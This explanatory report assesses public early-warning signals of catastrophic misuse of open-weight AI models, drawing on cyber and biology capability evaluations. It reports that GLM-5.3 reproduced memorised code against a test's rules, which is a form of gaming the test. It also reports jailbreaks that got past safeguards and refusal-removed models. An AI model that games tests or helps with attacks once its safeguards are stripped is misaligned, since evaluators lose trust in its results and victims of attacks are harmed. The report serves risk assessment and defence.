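# Early-warning indicators of catastrophic misuse of open-weight AI models

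## What an early warning of catastrophic misuse would have to show

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, known as weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Most people use these models for research, commercial products or private purposes. Some want help with crime, and a few might want help with an attack that kills many people. An early-warning indicator of such misuse is a public signal that changes early enough for someone to act before the harm occurs. Candidates include scores on tests of dangerous skills, counts of models that people have modified to obey any request, discussions on criminal and extremist forums, and reports of AI in malicious software. Whether any of these would warn of a catastrophe depends on what a catastrophe would require and how often the same signal appears when none is coming.

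### Open weights and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training and uses to turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges the ways of releasing a model on a scale. At one end, the developer keeps the model entirely in-house. Further along, customers use it through an app or a programming interface (API). At the other end, the developer publishes the weights, training data and code with no restriction on use. A model is open-weight if people can download its weights. Many open-weight models are not open source in the usual sense, because their developers withhold the training code or attach restrictive licences, as Meta does with its Llama models. The difference matters little for misuse, since licence terms will not stop someone who is planning a crime.

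Developers can build safeguards against misuse into a model by training it to refuse harmful requests or by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. They can also add external safeguards, such as input and output filters, customer identity checks and account bans. A company that runs its own closed model can use all of these, but publishing the weights removes most of them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains that a user who holds the weights can disable the external safeguards with no effort and can alter the model until it stops refusing. Hosting sites often label these refusal-removed models "uncensored" or "abliterated".

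Filtering a model's training data protects against hostile retraining better than adding defences afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes joint research with the non-profit EleutherAI and the University of Oxford in which filtering was more than ten times as effective. A well-filtered model lacks the harmful knowledge that a model trained to refuse still holds. Filtering does not always work, and Casper and colleagues cite one ineffective attempt on an OpenAI open-weight model. Because models differ in what they know, a count of copies with their refusals removed means little as an early warning without some measure of the underlying model's knowledge.

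After releasing a model's weights, the developer also can no longer see how people use it. The operator of a closed model can look for misuse in its traffic and cut off the customer responsible. Nobody can do this for a copy running on a private computer, or recall that copy. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not reverse the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute points out that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from hosting sites is a real barrier to casual users, though a motivated person can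 find a copy elsewhere.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, treats biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes, at least for models that a company serves through an API, because small-scale misuse will probably happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse does. This reasoning depends on someone noticing the small-scale misuse and someone withdrawing the model. Open weights can't be withdrawn, and people can notice their misuse only through traces that reach the public. A warning can therefore only prompt other measures: software companies can patch, suppliers can check buyers of sensitive materials more closely, police can investigate, and developers can hold back the next release.

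### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause a given harm, compared with what they could do without it. If a person's chance of success is p₁ with the model and p₀ without it, the uplift is p₁ − p₀. This difference depends on what other tools the person is assumed to have. The test in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is whether a model gives novices meaningful help towards known biological or chemical threats, relative to unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For its threshold on novel biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing the year keeps the baseline from rising as models improve. Compared with last month's models, the same system might show almost no uplift.

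The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose. This measure is appealing because withholding a model achieves little if an equally helpful one is already widely available. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small increments can compound. If each developer compares a new model only with the last one released and finds the difference tolerable, every release passes and no assessment records the total increase in risk. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, adds that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. An early warning has to measure the total risk, because an attacker will use the best model within reach, whichever release supplied it.

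### Where catastrophe begins

"Catastrophic" has no agreed meaning, and the definition chosen determines which events a signal has to predict. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, offers a usable definition. Under the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses.

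The law also requires that the incident involve a frontier model, meaning one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The model must give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. These limits fit open-weight misuse badly. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes a billion-dollar cyberattack that a person directs throughout with help from a downloaded model, and any harm from a model below the computing threshold. The legislature acknowledged part of this gap in its findings, which say that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. For judging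 signals, it makes sense to keep the law's thresholds for harm but drop its limits on route and computing power. "Catastrophic scale" below therefore means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

Under one of the law's exclusions, information from a model does not count if the public can already get it in substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a broadly trained, general-purpose AI system, so a developer cannot excuse an output by pointing to a rival's chatbot. This keeps the baseline from rising each time a slightly more capable model is released.

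New York and Illinois have followed California. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, uses the same figures as California's law and specifies that a fall in share value is not property damage. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the Illinois definition virtually identical to those of California and New York. The number of people is still a legislative choice, and an earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

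Companies and other governments often use far higher thresholds. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For legal compliance, OpenAI uses a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Anthropic declines to adopt a statutory number for its policy and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. In Britain, Global Government Forum's *UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security* reports that an earlier edition of the national register reserved "catastrophic" for more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or costs in the tens of billions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber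 Warnings* reports that the register rates an event with up to 200 deaths as "moderate".

An attack that killed 60 people would therefore meet California's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's internal one. The choice of threshold also affects which evidence is relevant, because the signs that precede a chemical attack on one building may have little to do with those that precede a pandemic. The severity of such events is probably heavy-tailed, with a few doing most of the harm, so success in predicting smaller events could be weak evidence of an ability to predict larger ones.

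### The conditions a catastrophe needs

Misuse on this scale requires several conditions to hold together. Someone must intend the harm, and a model capable of helping must be within that person's reach. The safeguards that would block the help must be absent. The person, with the model's assistance, must have enough skill and the necessary materials. Finally, the harm needs a way to spread from one act to many victims, for instance by contagion or through software that thousands of organisations run. In symbols,

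P(catastrophe) = P(intent) × P(capable model) × P(no safeguards) × P(skill and materials) × P(spread),

where each probability assumes that the conditions to its left already hold.

Because the risk is a product of these factors, a large change in one signal can leave it almost unchanged. If any factor is close to zero, so is the product. OpenAI gives the example of nuclear weapons, where the expertise is largely classified and a would-be builder also needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which no model can supply. A factor already close to one has little room to rise. Once everyone who wants a refusal-removed model can find one, ten thousand more copies add nothing to the risk.

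Different attackers also meet the conditions in different ways. Zhang proposes six attributes for describing them: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. All six concern means, so motive needs separate evidence. Anthropic distinguishes people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who might use a model to produce known weapons, from well-resourced teams that might use one in place of a world-leading specialist to design new ones. Its example of such a team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Forum monitoring probably covers novices, who may well ask strangers online for help, far better than funded teams, which have less need to ask and more reason to keep quiet.

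Each family of public signals bears on some of the conditions and leaves others untouched.

| Condition | Signals that bear on it | What those signals miss |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Talk on criminal and extremist forums; plots that come to light | People who plan in silence |
| A capable model within reach | Tests of cyber and biology skills; the capability gap, meaning how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on a given set of tests | Whether a real attacker could put the skill to use |
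| Absence of safeguards | Numbers and downloads of refusal-removed models | Who uses them, and for what |
| Skill and materials | Trials that compare people with and without a model; details of plots | Much of the trade in materials |
| A way to spread | Documented malware and intrusions, for cyber harm only | Contagion and other physical spread |

Documented malware has an advantage over other families of indicators, such as test scores, which show only that a model could have helped. A real intrusion involving a model shows that attackers had intent, a usable model and enough skill at the same time at least once, though on a small scale.

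### Lead time, hit rate, false alarms and coverage

A leading indicator changes before the harm it should predict, while a lagging indicator, such as a prosecution, changes only afterwards. Capability tests give the earliest warning, because a developer can run them before deciding whether to release a model. Copies with the model's refusals removed can appear only after the weights are released. Malware reports and foiled plots lag behind the events they describe, but they may still precede a worse event if smaller harms tend to come first. Most of the incident reports that SB 53 requires also lag, since they concern harm that has already happened.

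Lead time is the interval between a signal and the harm, during which someone could act. For the public, it starts on the day the signal is published. If a security company finds an AI-assisted attack in March and describes it in September, the public loses six months of warning. The hit rate is how often the signal appears when a catastrophe is approaching, and the false-alarm rate is how often it appears when none is. The signal's diagnostic value is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that observers can see. It is bound to be low for open-weight models because, as Casper and colleagues describe, they pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, often across several countries, with no central point from which anyone could track their use.

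These properties conflict with one another. An early signal usually reflects only one or two of the conditions, so it will also appear in many cases where the rest never follow. Nobody can measure a hit rate by counting, as a weather service does with storms, because that would require a long series of catastrophes and a record of what came before each. The rates have to come from judgement, so it is especially useful to see how much depends on them.

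In an invented example, catastrophic misuse has a 5% chance of occurring within the next two years unless someone intervenes. Of 1,000 possible worlds, 50 are dangerous in this sense and 950 are safe. A common signal that appears in 80% of dangerous worlds and 40% of safe ones would appear in 40 dangerous worlds and 380 safe ones, so an observer who sees it should put the danger at 40 in 420, or about 9.5%. A rare signal that appears in 30% of dangerous worlds and 2% of safe ones would appear in 15 dangerous worlds and 19 safe ones, so an observer who sees it should put the danger at 15 in 34, or about 44%.

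The common signal appears in far more of the dangerous cases than the rare one, but it barely changes the estimate because its diagnostic value is only 2, compared with 15 for the rare signal. Much of the everyday news about AI misuse is probably of the common kind. Forum users will boast about uncensored models, and hobbyists will upload new ones, whether or not anyone is preparing an attack.

The absence of the rare signal is even less informative. The signal is missing from 35 dangerous worlds and 931 safe ones, so not seeing it lowers the estimate only from 5% to about 3.6%. Its absence is less informative still when coverage is poor. If observers can see only half of the places where the signal might appear, they detect it half as often in both dangerous and safe worlds. A sighting still raises the estimate to 44%, but not seeing the signal lowers it only to about 4.3%.

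The absence of a signal can be strong evidence when the signal has a high hit rate. If the common signal failed to appear, the estimate would fall to about 1.7%. Capability tests are the most likely real example, and opinions on them differ. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view, that some evaluations help rule out a dangerous capability but a high score does not prove that the model has it. When a test is easier than the real task, OpenAI's reasoning is sound at the time of testing, because a model that fails the easier version will probably fail the harder one. But OpenAI also treats any single result as a lower bound, because better methods of drawing out a model's abilities may come later.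 Anyone can keep improving an open-weight model for years after the test, so a reassuring score becomes less reliable over time and Krueger's caution becomes the better guide.

Several signals together can be stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. In the invented example, seeing both the common and the rare signal would raise the probability of danger to about 61%, provided that neither signal made the other more likely within a given kind of world. Real signals seldom meet that condition. A popular new open-weight model will produce more refusal-removed copies, more forum talk about them and more criminals trying them out, all in the same month. Because all three result from the same release, counting them as separate warnings would overstate the evidence.

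## Cyber tests and the gap between open and closed models

Government institutes and security companies test how well AI models can break into computer systems. They run many of the same tests on open-weight and closed models, and closed models have consistently done better. The results therefore show roughly how long a new hacking skill stays behind a company's safeguards before a downloadable model has it too. This delay, called the capability gap, gives software makers and network owners time to prepare.

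### How testers measure the gap

A tester first chooses tasks that a computer can mark. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string of text. The tester then runs the open-weight model and earlier closed models on these tasks, with the same limits on attempts and on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Finally, the tester finds the closed model with the most similar score and subtracts its release date from that of the open-weight model. If an open-weight model from June performs like a closed model from February, the gap is four months.

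Matching is harder when the models have not all taken the same tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), borrows a solution from school examinations called item response theory. As CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains, each model i has an unknown capability θᵢ, each task j has an unknown difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

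pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

CAISI estimates the models' capabilities and the tasks' difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit all the results, so solving a task that most models fail raises a model's estimate more than solving an easy one. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a model's success rate on a task from 50% to about 91%. The method reduces all hacking skill to one number, so two models with the same number may be good at quite different things.

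### The estimates of July 2026

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, was the UK AI Security Institute's first public estimate of the gap. The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, and concluded that they trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

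The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as cryptography or finding flaws in software. Of these, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

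The higher figure comes from a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. UK AISI's range, "The Last Ones", represents a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

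Both open-weight models were much cheaper to run. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. One Opus run on the range therefore cost as much as about 70 V4-Pro runs, although repeating runs is of limited use if the model stalls early. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. These are list prices, and UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so the real costs may differ.

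UK AISI treats the range as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer ranges to draw on. When a model stalls, the institute can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The institute also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. It warns that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April.

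CAISI reached the same four-month figure for GLM-5.2 using different tasks. One of its benchmarks was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model has to write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that uses the flaw to carry out an attack. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available marks, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. On a set of hard capture-the-flag challenges, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, compared with an estimated 32% for V4-Pro and 70.5% for GPT-5.5. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking skill similar to that of Opus 4.6.

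These comparisons measure a model's skill, not how much help an attacker can get from it. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their external safeguards switched off, but a criminal using the public version of a closed model has to get past those safeguards. GLM-5.2 has no external safeguards when someone runs it privately, and it never refused in a separate check on ten ExploitBench tasks. An open-weight model that is four months behind on skill may therefore already be more useful to an attacker than a closed one.

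### Kimi K3

The next major open-weight release was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%, but it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models achieved it on 20 tasks on average. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models.

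In one of its ten runs, however, Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps. The institutes concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended corporate systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. For early warning, this single success probably matters more than the average, because an attacker can keep trying. If the true success rate were one in ten, the chance of at least one complete attack in ten runs would be 65%. But ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The two best closed models completed the range in six and seven runs out of ten.

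### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Two governments, a competitor and several independent groups have since tested it.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests on 29 September. The tests compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). If the attempts were independent, chance alone could easily account for this difference.

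Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells access to closed models and had justified restricting Mythos Preview by predicting that other developers would soon match it. The comparison with Claude's safeguards rests on Anthropic's testing alone, but government institutes have provided independent evidence of GLM-5.3's hacking ability. CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports CAISI's two main conclusions, that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and that it trailed the leading US systems by around four months.

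Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October with its own run of ExploitBench, described in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. With one attempt per task, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points out of 16, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 5.22 and GLM-5.2 at 3.37. It achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious kind of exploit, on 7 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 had managed none in July. Running all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679, or about $97 for each of the 7 exploits.

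GLM-5.3 did less well at long attacks. Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested it on 13 simulated attacks with many stages that depended on one another. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. AsiaOne notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test.

The most realistic result so far appeared in November. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the number of Firefox users at over 200 million. The Firefox exploits each cost about ten times as much as those in the Japanese test,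 where the model had to defeat only V8 rather than a whole browser.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Z.ai delayed releasing the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks of safety checks from 14 August, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the company released them afterwards. The lead time was therefore a little over four and a half months, or 143 days if the release came on 28 August. A release a few days earlier would barely change this estimate.

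This counts as lead time only if GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. The evidence for that is fairly good for building exploits. Besides Anthropic's near-tie, the two models scored close together on ExploitBench. CAISI's July score for Mythos Preview was 57.2%, while GLM-5.3 scored about 52% in the Japanese test, about 54% in Z.ai's own and about 61% in CAISI's, although CAISI took the best of three tries at each task. The evidence is weaker for long attacks across a network, where GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of Irregular's 13 scenarios, so the lead time for that skill may turn out to be longer.

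Defenders used at least part of the interval to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and Fasano and colleagues say that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and the Firefox test shows that a published fix can help an attacker.

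The case is also a small test of whether the gap can be used for forecasting. Adding UK AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months to 7 April gives a window from 7 August to 7 November, and GLM-5.3's weights arrived within it. The gap of 6 to 10 months measured in 2025 would have given a window from October 2026 to February 2027, and the weights arrived almost six weeks before that window opened. A single case can't show that the method is reliable, but it does show the danger of planning around last year's gap when the gap is shrinking.

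Tests of open-weight models usually come too late to give much warning. CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the weights came out, and its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after those weights. Only the Kimi K3 assessment came out before the developer's deadline, by four days. The useful warning came from the announcement of the closed model, which showed what open-weight models might be able to do some months later.

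### Why estimates differ

Epoch AI estimates a longer gap than CAISI does. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier, as measured by Epoch's index of cyber benchmarks.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 32-step simulated network | Just under 7 months |
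| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI, as reported by AsiaOne | GLM-5.3 | CAISI's September assessment | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Part of the disagreement may come from measuring the gap from different dates. UK AISI counts back from the open-weight model's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October, say that today's best open-weight model scores about the same as the top closed models of 6 to 7 months ago. If they are counting back from 23 October, the matching closed models date from between late March and late April, a period that includes the announcement of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI and CAISI would then agree about the match, and their gaps would differ only because Epoch AI was counting from two months after GLM-5.3's release. If Epoch AI is instead counting from the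 release itself, the matching models date from early 2026, and the two organisations disagree about which closed models GLM-5.3 matches.

A gap counted to the present grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, then drops suddenly. A measurement taken just before a major release will therefore look reassuring even though the gap is about to shrink. The gap at release is safer for planning because it shows how soon open-weight models can gain a skill.

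The measured gap also depends on the choice of tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, which Axios reports was better than Anthropic's closed model Fable 5. But it completed a far smaller share of Irregular's simulated attacks than GPT-6 Astra did. A test can also be too easy to separate the models. Epoch AI found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, which hid Mythos Preview's large lead in building exploits. On such tests, an open-weight model can seem to catch up simply because the leading model has no room to score higher.

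Matching a model to its nearest equivalent also means that a small change in score can move the estimated gap by months. Opus 4.5 came out in November and Opus 4.6 in February, so GLM-5.2's gap is either about seven months or about four, depending on which it resembles more. Scores also vary between evaluations. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment published the same month.

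Estimates of general ability are a poor substitute for cyber tests because a model's hacking skill may be well ahead of or behind its overall level. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind on hacking. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier in general capability and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

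### What the scores leave out

Simulated networks are easier to attack than most real ones. "The Last Ones" has no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers built in a route to the final target. A model that succeeds there once in ten runs might be detected on a real network during its failed attempts. ExploitBench has a similar limitation, because it tests V8 alone, without the browser's other layers of protection. The Firefox result weakens this objection to tests of exploit building, but it does not show how an open-weight model would fare against a defended network.

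Other errors make models look weaker than they are. Japan's AI Safety Institute at first gave GLM-5.3 an average of 0.61 points out of 16, below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. According to the logs, the model had never submitted anything for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings, mostly concerning how the model received its own earlier reasoning, and the average rose to 8.34. GLM-5.2's average rose only to 3.37. Had the institute published the first result, readers would have concluded that Z.ai's new model was far less dangerous than the old one.

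Attackers can adjust a model's tools and settings as freely as testers can, and they have more time to do it. According to 日本時事新聞, the institute itself cautions that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not show that an open-weight model lacks it.

Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes further tests in which Irregular planted flaws in publicly available code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The rules of that test did not forbid using remembered code, but GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced memorised code to reach the right answer in a separate test that did forbid it.

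A model that remembers the original code can more easily spot a planted flaw, but this doesn't help it find a flaw that was always in the code. These scores therefore probably overstate GLM-5.3's ability to discover new vulnerabilities. The effect on the capability gap is less clear, because Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorised code too. If memorisation inflates both sets of scores equally, the gap stays about the same. Cheating is also less of a concern with the ExploitBench results, because the marking software runs each exploit and checks what it does. However, ExploitBench also uses known flaws that a model may have read about in training.

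Even an accurate score leaves out most of what an attack requires. In a study of how fast AI can turn security fixes into exploits, Anthropic points out that attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. It adds that building the exploit has historically been the hardest part to staff, because few people have the skill. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the cybercrime economy. On that view, better exploits alone would change little for most criminals, and the larger danger is a private AI agent that can help with many stages of an intrusion. If Saxe is right, network simulations are the more relevant tests, and open-weight models have lagged most on them.

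Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that by early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. That is too short a period to be reassuring. High cyber scores would probably precede a catastrophic attack that relied on an open-weight model, but they also appear whenever open-weight models improve, whether or not anyone plans such an attack. An open-weight model repeatedly getting through a network with active defenders would be a much rarer signal, and stronger evidence of danger than the gap between open and closed models narrowing by another month.

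## Biology tests and trials with human participants

Researchers can test a software exploit by running it on a computer, but they cannot safely or legally rehearse a biological attack, so they use substitutes. The simplest are knowledge questions, which a model answers on its own. Troubleshooting questions are more practical, because the model has to work out why a described piece of laboratory work went wrong. In a planning exercise, people with different tools draw up plans for an imagined attack, and assessors compare the results. In a laboratory trial, people with and without access to a model attempt harmless laboratory work.

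The more closely a test or trial resembles a real attack, the longer it takes and the more it costs. As a result, there are many test scores for open-weight models, but the main published laboratory trials are few and used closed models.

| Evidence | What a strong result can signal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The model holds specialist knowledge | Whether a novice would know what to ask, or could act on the answer |
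| Troubleshooting questions | The model can stand in for some of an expert's advice | Whether a novice could describe the problem and carry out the remedy |
| Planning exercises | People write better plans with the model | Whether the plans would work |
| Laboratory trials | People do better physical work with the model | Whether they could obtain materials and equipment and complete a whole project |

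### When every model beats the experts

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) contains the widest recent comparison of open models. Reflection tested Beam, its first open-weight model, and 12 other open models on four sets of biology questions. In three of the sets, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must pick all the correct ones and no others. Random guessing would succeed at most about one time in 16. The expert figures below are scores that match or exceed a typical specialist's.

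| Test | Questions | Experts | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

Even the weakest of the 13 models beat the expert figure, by 10 points on the molecular biology test and 17 points on the human pathogen test. The first time an open-weight model did this, the result was informative. The next open-weight model will almost certainly beat the figure too, whether or not a catastrophe is approaching, so another such score is no longer a warning.

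The tests have also become poor at ranking models. Kimi K3 scored the same on the virology questions as its predecessor, Kimi K2.6. On the human pathogen test, the top five models scored within one percentage point of each other, but the sampling error on 100 questions is about five points.

Many of the experts do laboratory work for a living, yet they got most of the questions wrong. The ability to answer such questions therefore doesn't determine who can do the work, so a model whose score rises from 50% to 70% may be no more useful to a novice in the laboratory. But if a new open-weight model scores far lower on these tests than others of its size, its developer has probably succeeded in filtering hazardous material out of the training data.

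Developers use these tests to justify releases. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's risk framework to an open model, sorts its biology tests into public tests, private tests of dual-use knowledge and private tests of high-risk capabilities. It puts the human pathogen test in the high-risk group and concludes that releasing the model was unlikely to increase catastrophic risk. If every current open model scores above expert level on that test, developers can no longer use it to identify which releases should cause concern.

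Reflection also ran tests in which a model works through a biology problem on a computer over many steps. On one set of ten problems, three open models succeeded on every attempt and Beam succeeded on 82%. These tasks are closer to real work than multiple-choice questions, but they don't require anyone to physically make anything. Models are also nearing the maximum score on them, as they are on multiple-choice questions, and ten problems are too few to support firm conclusions.

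### OpenAI's worst-case test and what followed

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to account for further training by an attacker. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models of the time, gpt-oss might have raised biological capability slightly but did not substantially advance it. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

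The study set a useful precedent, but its conclusion is specific to 2025. Reflection's November scores come from models with their original training intact, so they are a lower bound on what a determined user could get from them. On World-Class Biology, for instance, Beam refused 4.9% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 37.9% to 39.8% when Reflection excluded refusals.

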